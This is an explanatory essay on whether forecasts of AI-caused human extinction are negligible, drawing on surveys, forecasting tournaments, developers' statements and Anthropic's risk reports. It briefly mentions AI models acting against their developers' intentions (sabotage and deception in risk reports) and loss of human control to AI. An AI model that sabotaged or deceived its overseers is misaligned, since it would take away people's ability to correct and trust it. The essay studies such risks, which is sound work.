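# Whether published estimates of AI-caused extinction are small enough to count as negligible

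## What would make a probability of extinction negligible?

Published estimates of the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate among superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-run forecasts, was 0.38% by 2100, according to a post by Rose Hadshar and the tournament's organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI developer Anthropic, put the chance above 10% within a decade. Some critics say that arguments from such figures resemble Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger promises a payoff so huge that even a negligible chance of it seems to justify handing over one's wallet. The usual reply, given in *Big Bang, Low Bar*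 (2023), is that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny".

A probability of 0.38% is about 1 in 263. Whether that counts as tiny depends on the outcome, the period the estimate covers, and what someone proposes to do because they consider it tiny.

### Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines extinction as the death of all humans, so a disaster that killed billions would not count if anyone survived. The 2022 tournament's definition also included a fall in the world's population below 5,000.

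Existential catastrophe includes extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, so people can survive one. Sienicki and Sienicki describe two cases that people would survive. In one, civilisation collapses and can never rebuild. In the other, humans stay numerous, and perhaps prosperous, but permanently lose any real influence over where civilisation goes. The forecasting studies define global catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, which today would be about 800 million people.

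Every extinction is an existential catastrophe, so the probability of existential catastrophe must be at least as high as that of extinction. A global catastrophe isn't always existential, since humanity might lose a tenth of its members and recover completely. An existential catastrophe might also kill no one, as with a permanent loss of control to machines.

The ratio between the probability of global catastrophe and the probability of extinction varies by forecaster and by hazard. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the tournament's medians for all causes together by 2100: superforecasters put global catastrophe at 9% and extinction at 1%, while experts put them at 20% and 6%. For AI, the superforecasters' medians were 2.13% for global catastrophe and 0.38% for extinction, which suggests that roughly one AI catastrophe in six would cause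 extinction. For nuclear weapons they were 4% and 0.074%, or about one in 54. These ratios are rough, because the two medians may come from different people. Confusing the two outcomes would also reverse the ranking of the hazards, since the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a global catastrophe, but AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

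Estimates of broader or vaguer outcomes are sometimes presented as estimates of extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites the philosopher Toby Ord for a one-in-six probability of human extinction by 2100. Ord's figure is the probability of existential catastrophe by 2120, and he defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked respondents about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", but the caption over their answers mentions only extinction. Some public figures give a probability without naming a specific outcome. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) listed his figure beside other people's estimates of extinction.

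Even the terms vary between groups. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the tournament's lead author, treats extinction risk and catastrophic risk as two types of "existential catastrophe", although on Ord's definition the death of a tenth of humanity need not be existential. Confusing these terms usually makes extinction look less negligible than the forecaster thinks it is. An estimate that includes disempowerment, for example, is at least as high as the same person's estimate for extinction alone, and may be much higher.

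### Three meanings of "negligible"

In decision theory, a negligible probability is one that a rational agent may treat as zero. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, recommends treating very small probabilities this way, whatever is at stake. Philosophers call this Nicolausian discounting, and it applies to probabilities below a cutoff. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. An agent who always maximises expected utility will give up nearly everything for a minute chance of a vast enough prize, and Monton objects that such an agent will very probably end up poor and close to death for no good reason.

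Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, describes how an agent behaves after excluding a possibility from a decision. The agent no longer cares whether the risk is small or much smaller, or whether the excluded outcome is bad or far worse, and will refuse any bet on it, however generous the terms. Someone who put AI-caused extinction below the cutoff would therefore pay nothing to halve the risk, and would not object to a project that doubled it, so long as the doubled figure stayed below the cutoff.

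It is also unclear what the cutoff should apply to. Cibinel's *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) points out that in some lotteries every outcome has a small probability, yet an agent should not ignore any of them. Extinction risk can be divided up in a similar way. If a 0.38% probability is spread evenly over the roughly 28,500 days from the end of 2022 to the end of 2100, each day carries a chance of about 1 in 7.5 million. An agent who applied a cutoff of one in a million to each day separately would therefore ignore the whole risk.

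Regulators treat a risk as negligible, or de minimis, when they consider it too small to need rules or inspections. The term comes from the legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. An agency has limited staff and its rules cost money to follow, so below some level of risk its effort does more good elsewhere. It can class a hazard as de minimis while accepting that the harm could happen. The manufacturer can still fix the fault, and a cautious customer can still avoid the product. The decision can also depend on factors other than probability, such as how many people are exposed. An agency might reasonably leave alone a danger to a hundred people but act on one that is equally likely to kill each of a hundred million.

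A risk can also be negligible in a moral sense, when it is too small to give the person who bears it a complaint against whoever imposes it. Anyone who drives down a street puts the people on the pavement in slight danger, but most of us think a careful driver does them no wrong. Someone may impose a risk this small without asking for consent or offering compensation. The act may still be wrong all things considered, because on many moral views small risks to many people add up to something serious even if no single person can object.

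A hypothetical example shows how these meanings differ. Suppose a food additive gives each of 8 billion people an independent one-in-a-million chance of death. Each consumer has at most a weak complaint. But around 8,000 people will almost certainly die, which is reason enough for a regulator to look at the additive. A decision maker who rounded each person's risk down to zero would wrongly conclude that nobody would die.

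### Individual risk and expected deaths

The additive is nearly certain to harm someone in the population, but the risk to each member is minute. A person's individual risk from a hazard is the probability that it kills them, which equals the probability that the event happens multiplied by the probability that the person dies if it does. For a factory explosion or a plane crash somewhere in the world, the second probability is close to zero for nearly everyone. For extinction it is 1, so the probability of extinction is also each living person's individual risk from it.

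The tournament's looser definition of extinction, which allows for some survivors, barely changes a person's risk of dying. If 5,000 people out of 8 billion survived, each person's chance of surviving would be about 1 in 1.6 million. Age makes a bigger difference. A child who would otherwise live to 2100 faces the full 0.38% risk, while someone who would otherwise die of old age in 2050 faces only the risk before then, for which the superforecasters' median estimate was 0.03%.

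The probability of extinction is also only a lower bound on each person's risk of dying because of AI, since lesser disasters kill people too. The superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance of a global catastrophe from AI and a 0.38% chance of extinction, which leaves 1.75% for catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity but not everyone. These add at least 0.175 percentage points to the average person's risk, for a total of roughly 0.55% by 2100.

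Expected deaths from extinction are the population multiplied by the probability of extinction. For a population of 8 billion, a probability of 0.38% gives about 30 million expected deaths, and 10% gives 800 million. Expected deaths grow with the population even if the risk to each person stays the same. If only 8 million people existed, a 0.38% chance of extinction would pose the same risk to each of them as it does to each of us, but expected deaths would be about 30,000.

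The figure of 30 million deaths is an average over possible futures in which extinction either kills 8 billion people or does not happen. An agent who applies a cutoff does so before multiplying the probability by the number of deaths, so a probability below the cutoff contributes no expected deaths, however many people the outcome would kill. The figure also leaves out everyone who might have been born later. Arguments that count those future people involve far larger stakes, and the combination of enormous stakes with a low probability invites the comparison with Pascal's mugging.

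### Annualised risk

Hubinger's figure covers ten years and the superforecasters' covers about 78. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against directly combining estimates with different time horizons or outcomes. Converting each probability to a constant annual chance adjusts for the different horizons, but not for the different outcomes.

Let p be the probability of extinction over T years, and let h be the annualised risk. Humanity gets through one year with probability 1 − h, and through T years in a row with probability (1 − h)^T. That has to equal 1 − p, the chance of surviving the whole period. Solving for h gives

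h = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/T)

For a 0.38% chance over 78 years, the annual probability h is about 0.0049%, or 1 in 20,000. For a 10% chance over ten years, it is about 1.05%, or 1 in 95. The published estimates differ by a factor of 26, but the annual probabilities differ by a factor of more than 200 because the higher estimate covers a much shorter period. For probabilities this low, dividing the total probability p by the number of years T gives nearly the same answer as h. This approximation becomes less accurate as p rises. For a 50% chance over ten years, it gives 5% a year, while the correct figure is 6.7%.

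The formula assumes that every year is equally dangerous, but the real hazard may vary. The superforecasters clearly expected it to rise. Their medians for extinction from AI were 0.0001% by 2030, 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100. If we treat these medians as a single forecast, which is again a simplification, they imply a yearly chance of about 1 in 8 million up to 2030, 1 in 67,000 over the next two decades and 1 in 14,000 in the second half of the century. The hazard might also rise and then fall. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws on the same tournament for evidence of a "time of perils", a stretch of years in which new technology makes the world unusually dangerous. The same forecast can therefore be above or below an annual cutoff, depending on the period considered. With a cutoff of one in a million a year, the superforecasters' average of 1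 in 20,000 would be well above it, but their yearly chance up to 2030 would be below it.

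## What probabilities do AI researchers and developers give?

In late 2023, Katja Grace of the research organisation AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in the previous year. They got 2,778 replies, from about 15% of the researchers they contacted. Their paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, still appears to be the largest collection of such probabilities from people in the field.

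Nearly all the respondents answered a general question about the long run. They were asked to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of an extremely bad one. Each respondent also received one of three questions about extinction itself, all of which grouped it with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

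| Outcome | Number of answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction, once machines can do every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

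The means are well above the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. When the question had no time limit, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points, so at least a quarter of respondents gave 19% or more. The median is the better guide to what a typical researcher thinks, but sources often quote only the mean. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, gives the survey's result as a mean extinction risk of 14.4% within 100 years, without mentioning that the median was 5% or that the question also covered disempowerment.

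On the general question, 38% of respondents gave the extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 10%. On the three extinction questions, the share giving at least 10% ranged from 41.2% to 51.4%. About two-thirds of all respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%.

The question about losing control of AI drew higher answers than the question about AI advances in general. It should have drawn lower ones, because losing control is only one of the ways in which AI could destroy or disempower humanity. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the wording seems to have doubled the typical answer. A factor of two matters little in deciding whether a probability is negligible. Later sections discuss much larger effects of wording.

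More importantly, none of these answers is an estimate of extinction alone. If literal extinction made up only a tenth of the risk that a typical respondent had in mind, the median on the 100-year question would fall from 5% to 0.5%, still slightly above the superforecasters' 0.38%. Without that reduction, 5% over 100 years is an annual risk of about 1 in 1,950, roughly ten times the superforecasters' average.

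### Has opinion changed since 2023?

The survey is now three years old, and its respondents underestimated how fast AI would improve. They expected AI to take 27 years to solve long-standing mathematical problems such as the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, on 8 September 2026 (Klainerman, 2026, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*).

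The survey's history gives little reason to think that the same researchers would give higher probabilities of extinction today, though they might, since faster progress leaves less time to make the technology safe. Grace and her colleagues had run a similar survey in 2022, and over the following year the date by which respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. But the medians for two extinction questions asked in both years stayed at 5% and 10%, and on the general question the mean for extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%.

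No later survey of researchers on this scale seems to have replaced the 2023 survey. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) is a survey of AI experts, but it was designed to explain their disagreement. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe.) Its main finding was that many experts who are highly skilled in machine learning know little about the basic concepts of AI safety. That may help explain why respondents in 2023 who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher figures. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, but people who are already worried may also be more likely to read them.

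In March 2026, Kestin and Soares still used the 2023 survey as their benchmark for expert opinion in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They polled the audience before and after a Harvard talk by Soares, who argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Before the talk, the median answer of the 89 people who completed both polls was in the 40% to 60% band. This is weak evidence of what researchers think, because the audience had chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and only ten of them described themselves as experts. The question also told them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which should lead to higher estimates than a question that allows for government intervention.

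### Statements by named developers and researchers

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement included no probability, and although individuals have since given many, few specify both an outcome and a time period.

Dario Amodei gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, quote another version, in which he put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for human civilisation as a whole at 10–25%. Neither phrase mentions extinction or a date, so the figures are only an upper limit on his probability of extinction. Scher and colleagues also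 quote Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists alive, as giving a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic", which is likewise only an upper limit on his probability of extinction.

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, as saying he would tell governments there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years. That is about 1 in 190 a year. It also quotes a remark from April 2024 in which he put "the existential threat" at more than 50%. He did not define the term in that remark, but the two figures may be consistent if he meant it to cover more than extinction.

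Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, which he announced on X on 8 September 2026, prompted a burst of such statements. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a language model. In his posts, which Maxwell (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". He gave no probability, and "could" is compatible with 50% or with 0.1%.

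Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was right and gave his own estimate of the probability that AI will kill all humans: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning a way to ensure that AI far more capable than people would act in line with human goals.

This is the clearest of the developers' estimates. It specifies literal extinction within ten years, though it sets only a lower bound, so Hubinger might believe 11% or 60%. Some of the coverage made the claim less precise. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* kept the essentials, but the summary of Maxwell's article added the condition "without proper safeguards", which Hubinger's post did not contain. A probability that assumes no safeguards would have to be lowered to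 account for the chance that someone builds them, whereas Hubinger's figure, as he wrote it, already reflects whatever safeguards he expects. A photo caption in The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026) dropped the word "all", leaving a 10% chance that AI could "kill humans", which is a far weaker claim.

Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected statements from nine people in the industry, including Coxon and Hubinger. Anna Wang of Anthropic, formerly of Google DeepMind, called Coxon's worry "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June, agreed that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was also worried but wrote that he didn't know his probability of literal extinction. Hinton told the BBC that 10% was a reasonable estimate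 for extinction.

Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei, also supported the warning. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Such a loss of control would not necessarily kill anyone, and the quotation includes no percentage. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists his estimate of "doom" as 46%, but warns that the term can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe in general.

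Some critics object to that looseness. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, a title taken from a phrase of the AI researcher Samuel Marks, Benthall (2026) asks what outcomes could possibly be similarly bad. The usual answer is permanent disempowerment, which Grace and her colleagues included in their questions. Benthall's objection still has some merit, because someone who thinks disempowerment likely and extinction very unlikely could give the same number as someone who thinks the reverse.

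These statements also come from people who chose to speak, mostly because they were alarmed, so they can't show what a typical developer believes. Wang's remark about her peers is some evidence that the worry is widespread, but it doesn't measure how many of them share it. The individual figures in *The AI Risk Spectrum* range from less than 0.01% to 99.9%, and the low figure belongs with the forecasts in the next section. The survey is better evidence of typical opinion, even though it is older and its questions are broader.

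### How can one model's risk be low if the decade's risk is 10%?

Anthropic's assessments of its own models are much less alarming. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions, meaning actions that go against their developers' intentions, to be "very low, but not fully negligible". NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* reported the verdict on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, as "very low but not negligible". In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) again judged the risk to be "very low", this time for Claude Mythos 5.

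Anthropic's most recent general assessment, its *Risk Report* (2026), raised the rating to "low" in August. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its next model, dated 1 September, attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. It concludes overall that "the risk of catastrophic harm caused by misalignment of our models remains low". In November, Mowshowitz tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the risk from the model after that one was still low.

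A week after the September verdict, Hubinger, the head of alignment science at the same company, put the probability that AI will kill everyone above 10%. He knew about these assessments because he had been one of two internal reviewers of the October 2025 report.

The verdict concerns models that Anthropic has already built, while Hubinger's estimate covers every system that any developer builds over the next ten years, including superintelligent ones. The verdict also covers only misalignment, but AI could kill everyone in other ways, for instance if people used it to make a weapon. According to Maxwell, Hubinger considers the risk from current models low. Coxon similarly told CNN that he is scared of AI that improves itself, not of what today's models can do.

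A small risk can also grow into a large one. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of extinction from AI is 1 in 10,000 in the first year and doubles every year after that. In the tenth year it is about 5%, and the total over the decade is 9.9%. Somebody assessing only the first year's models could reasonably call the risk very low, but about half of the decade's risk would come in the final year, from models that nobody could test in the first.

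The same thing can happen without models becoming more dangerous if there are enough of them. If the world's developers released 30 advanced models a year, each with an independent 1-in-2,850 chance of causing extinction, the total risk from the 300 models released over ten years would again be about 10%. A decision maker who judged each model separately and ignored any risk below 1 in 1,000 would approve all 300.

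So a "low" verdict on today's models is only weak evidence against a 10% risk over the decade, and a 10% estimate for the decade is no reason to think that today's models are dangerous. The verdicts are hard to compare with any cutoff because "low" and "very low" are not numbers. Anthropic's earlier phrase "not negligible" does show that it was unwilling to treat the risk from its own models as zero, even when it considered that risk very low.

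### Do developers gain from alarming figures?

Some people suspect that AI companies exaggerate the danger because it makes their products sound powerful. Benthall points out that the latest warnings came as AI companies were about to sell shares to the public for the first time, and as their products were taking off. SecurityWeek's *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic presents its share offering as a step towards reducing the risks it believes AI poses. For an investor who accepts this, the danger is a reason to buy the shares. Klainerman finds it paradoxical that some of the most aggressive AI developers signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

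But the companies could also have an interest in understating the risk, because talk of extinction frightens customers and invites regulation. Members of the US House of Representatives have introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, and Coxon's and Hubinger's comments led a former British minister to call for an international treaty on superintelligence. A company that wanted to sell as much as possible, as soon as possible, would be unlikely to welcome either. Large companies might accept rules that would ruin smaller competitors, but that motive is less convincing when the demand is to slow down the most advanced developers. Coxon claimed that public statements are already biased towards reassurance. He said that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" and admit in private that they are afraid.

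The Straits Times reports that Anthropic warns investors in its share prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning isn't strong evidence that the company is being unusually candid or trying to sound impressive, because companies list every serious risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly so that investors who lose money can't later complain that they weren't warned.

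Employees' interests can differ from their company's. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% higher chance of survival. Zeteo asked whether he would still do so once the share sale brought in billions, which is a fair question because making such a promise requires no sacrifice. Coxon, however, did give something up by resigning. Neither he nor Turner still worked for the companies they were describing, so they had less to gain from making those companies' products sound impressive. Former employees can have other motives, though, such as a grievance or a wish for attention.

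Self-interest is a much weaker explanation for the 2023 survey's results. One anonymous answer among thousands could not have moved a company's share price, and the survey took place well before the recent share offerings. If anything, researchers' estimates might be biased downward. Kestin and Soares suggest that career choice could have this effect, perhaps because people who think AI is very dangerous are less willing to work on building it.

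Even after correcting for a large exaggeration, the estimates would be well above those of the superforecasters. If Hubinger privately believed the risk was a tenth of his published minimum, that would be 1% within a decade, or about 1 in 1,000 a year. This is about 20 times the superforecasters' average annual risk.

Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, raises a different objection, which applies even if everyone giving estimates is sincere. When the head of alignment science at Anthropic says 10%, journalists and the public assume that this is an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. This is a reason to trust the 10% less, but it doesn't justify replacing it with a smaller number, and it applies equally to an estimate of 0.01%.

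## What do forecasters say, and how low do the lowest figures go?

Nobody has a record of predicting extinctions, but superforecasters have a good record on other questions. Most earned the title through their accuracy in the Good Judgment Project's geopolitical tournaments, and the rest through their results on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites evidence that they stayed accurate for several years. However, most of the evidence on forecasting skill concerns events no more than two years away, which are much easier to predict than events as distant as 2100.

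### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants from June to October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but 88 superforecasters answered the question about extinction from AI, so the two totals are probably swapped. That question covered extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and its definition of extinction included any fall in the world's population below 5,000.

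Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward the forecaster, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Each participant gave a probability and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and those who predicted the others' answers best scored highest. The organisers also offered prizes for good written arguments. Participants revised their forecasts over four stages while discussing them in teams.

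| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI: superforecasters (88 answers) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from AI: AI experts (29 answers) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Global catastrophe from AI: superforecasters (88 answers) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Global catastrophe from AI: AI experts (30 answers) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

In relative terms, the groups disagreed most about the near future. The AI experts' median estimate for extinction was about eight times the superforecasters' for 2100, but 37 times for 2050 and 200 times for 2030.

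Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed the evidence as ideal reasoners do. They suggest that participants instead looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, since nobody would show them to be wrong for decades. The participants who worried most about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. But sceptics who give figures such as 0.001% for 2100 are just as safe from correction this decade.

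The participants who were best at predicting other people's answers, a skill measured by their reciprocal scores, gave lower probabilities. Among the top fifth by this measure, the median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters, or about 1 in 1,100, and 0.24% for AI experts. If people with this skill are also more accurate about the distant future, these are better estimates than the headline medians. One reason for doubt, according to Hadshar, is that superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, who are a small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other. The top fifth of AI experts was also only five people.

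The experts' 3% may be higher than a wider sample would have given. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which many people worry about AI, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement also pointed to the dropout rate, which was 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. People with a strong interest in the end of the world may have been more likely to stay. However, AI researchers who had no connection with the tournament gave a median of 5% in the 2023 survey, though for a broader outcome.

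### Why were the superforecasters' figures so low?

Some of their arguments were about how hard it would be to kill everyone. Millions of people live in very remote places, and hunting them down would take a hostile AI a lot of effort for little gain. People would also fight back. These arguments don't rule out an AI disaster that kills a large share of humanity, which helps explain why the superforecasters thought a global catastrophe was more than five times as likely as extinction.

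Other arguments were about whether sufficiently advanced AI would exist at all. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave only a 13% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070, where AGI meant cheap AI systems that could fully replace human labour or change the world as profoundly. A low probability of extinction follows fairly naturally from that forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants, especially superforecasters, underestimated later AI progress.

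The same survey asked participants to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070. In the tournament itself, the 78 superforecasters who replied had given a median of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100. Under the new assumption, their median was 1% for 2100 and 3% for 2200. The AI experts' median for 2100 rose from 2% to 6%.

Hadshar concludes that superforecasters more than quadruple their estimate of the risk if they assume AGI. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the question, as Hadshar quotes it, was about human extinction and did not specify AI as the cause. The superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes was already 1% without any assumption about AGI, so some of the apparent increase may come from nuclear war, pandemics and other hazards. Even if AI accounted for all of the increase, the superforecasters' 1% would still be well below the experts' 6%, so the two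 groups must have disagreed about more than when AGI would arrive.

The superforecasters thought that even a 0.38% risk deserved resources. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the various risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. A third question asked them to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything to prevent catastrophes, and the superforecasters' final answers put nuclear weapons first and AI second.

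### Below the medians

A median of 0.38% means about half of the superforecasters gave that figure or less, but it doesn't show how much less. In the individual answers, which the organisers released, some participants put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at exactly zero. Among the superforecasters' answers above zero, the highest was about 100 billion times the lowest. Since no probability can exceed 100%, the lowest was at most about 1 in 100 billion.

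Seven of the experts and superforecasters answered zero. Among the rest, the 5th percentile was 0.0000945%, slightly below one in a million, and the 95th percentile was 37%. If the sample was the 117 people behind the two medians for 2100, only about a dozen, or one in ten, gave a probability below one in a million. Most of the AI experts' answers were between about 1 in 1,000 and near certainty, and two were far below that range.

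The superforecasters' median for 2030 was one in a million, so about half of them gave that or less, but one superforecaster's first answer was 21.9%. Most of the AI experts' answers for 2100 fell within three orders of magnitude, while their answers for 2030 were spread over about ten.

A probability of exactly zero is a much stronger claim than a very small one. In Bayesian reasoning, a person revises a belief by multiplying its odds by a number that reflects the strength of the new evidence, so odds of zero stay at zero whatever the evidence. Someone who meant zero literally would still see no chance of extinction after AI had killed half of humanity. Most of the seven probably meant only that the risk was too small to bother writing down, which is close to what philosophers mean by treating a probability as zero. A few may have meant it literally. One participant recalled a teammate who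 thought that humanity could not die out unless God ended the world.

Carelessness may explain some of the other extreme answers. Participants reported seeing teammates give an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. Even a careful superforecaster has no track record showing that they can tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion risk. Testing that skill would require millions of such forecasts with known outcomes.

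When the answers are this far apart, the method of combining them matters a great deal. The lowest answers barely affect the ordinary mean. If one of 88 superforecasters changed an answer from one in a million to zero, the mean would fall by about a millionth of a percentage point, while a change from 1% to 50% would raise it by more than half a percentage point. The geometric mean, which is the 88th root of the product of all 88 answers, has the opposite weakness, because a single zero makes the result zero. The median avoids both problems but doesn't reflect how extreme the extreme answers are.

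Sceptics outside the tournament seldom give numbers, but the philosopher David Thorstad did in 2021. When pressed for his probability of AI "doom" by 2070, he gave 0.00002%, or 1 in 5 million. "Doom" usually covers more than extinction, so his probability of extinction alone was probably lower still. His figure is far below the developers' estimates, but more than a tenth of the superforecasters gave even lower figures for 2100, a later deadline. Hadshar also lists an estimate by Fodor of 0.0005% by 2120, or 1 in 200,000.

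Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, has declined to give an exact figure but considers extinction from AI less likely than extinction from an asteroid. This comparison is presumably the source of the "less than 0.01%" at the bottom of the list in *The AI Risk Spectrum*. A common estimate of the asteroid risk is about one in a million per century, which would put LeCun's probability below 0.0001%.

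LeCun's comparison can be roughly checked against the tournament, because forecasters in the tournament also estimated the risk of extinction from all causes that humans do not create, such as asteroids and volcanoes. The superforecasters' median for 2100 was 0.0043%, so they thought AI was nearly 90 times as likely to cause extinction as all these natural causes combined. For 2030, they put natural causes higher, at 0.0004% compared with 0.0001% for AI. LeCun's ranking was therefore close to the typical superforecaster's view in 2022 of the risks up to 2030, but far from their view of the risks up to 2100.

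### Could more discussion bring the two sides together?

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the superforecasters had not spent enough time on the arguments about AI. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited eleven sceptics and eleven people concerned about AI (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*).

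The organisers chose the sceptics from tournament participants who had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and who had argued well and seemed easy to work with. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, and the organisers expected each to put the probability above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, suggested the first candidates.

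The outcome was an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined more narrowly than usual. It covered extinction and a collapse that kept either the population below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A future in which billions of people lived comfortably under the permanent control of machines would not count. These figures are therefore closer to extinction estimates than most estimates of existential catastrophe are.

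The sceptics' median went from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%. The gap is this large mostly because of how the organisers chose the participants. A superforecaster who had given 5% in the tournament could not have joined the sceptics, so their 0.12% isn't a second, independent finding that superforecasters consider the risk small. The study did show that the gap persisted despite a serious effort to close it. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

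The lowest initial forecast, from one sceptic, was 0.0000001%, or one in a billion, but by the end nobody was below 0.0001%, or one in a million. Part of this rise may be accidental, since one sceptic raised a forecast only to correct a typing error. The highest final forecast among the sceptics was 2%, just below the lowest among the concerned participants, 2.4%. A few higher answers raised the sceptics' mean to 0.46%, almost four times their median.

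Both sides expected powerful AI, giving a probability of around 90% that AI would outperform humans by 2100 in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others, as it was for many large mammals when humans reached their continents.

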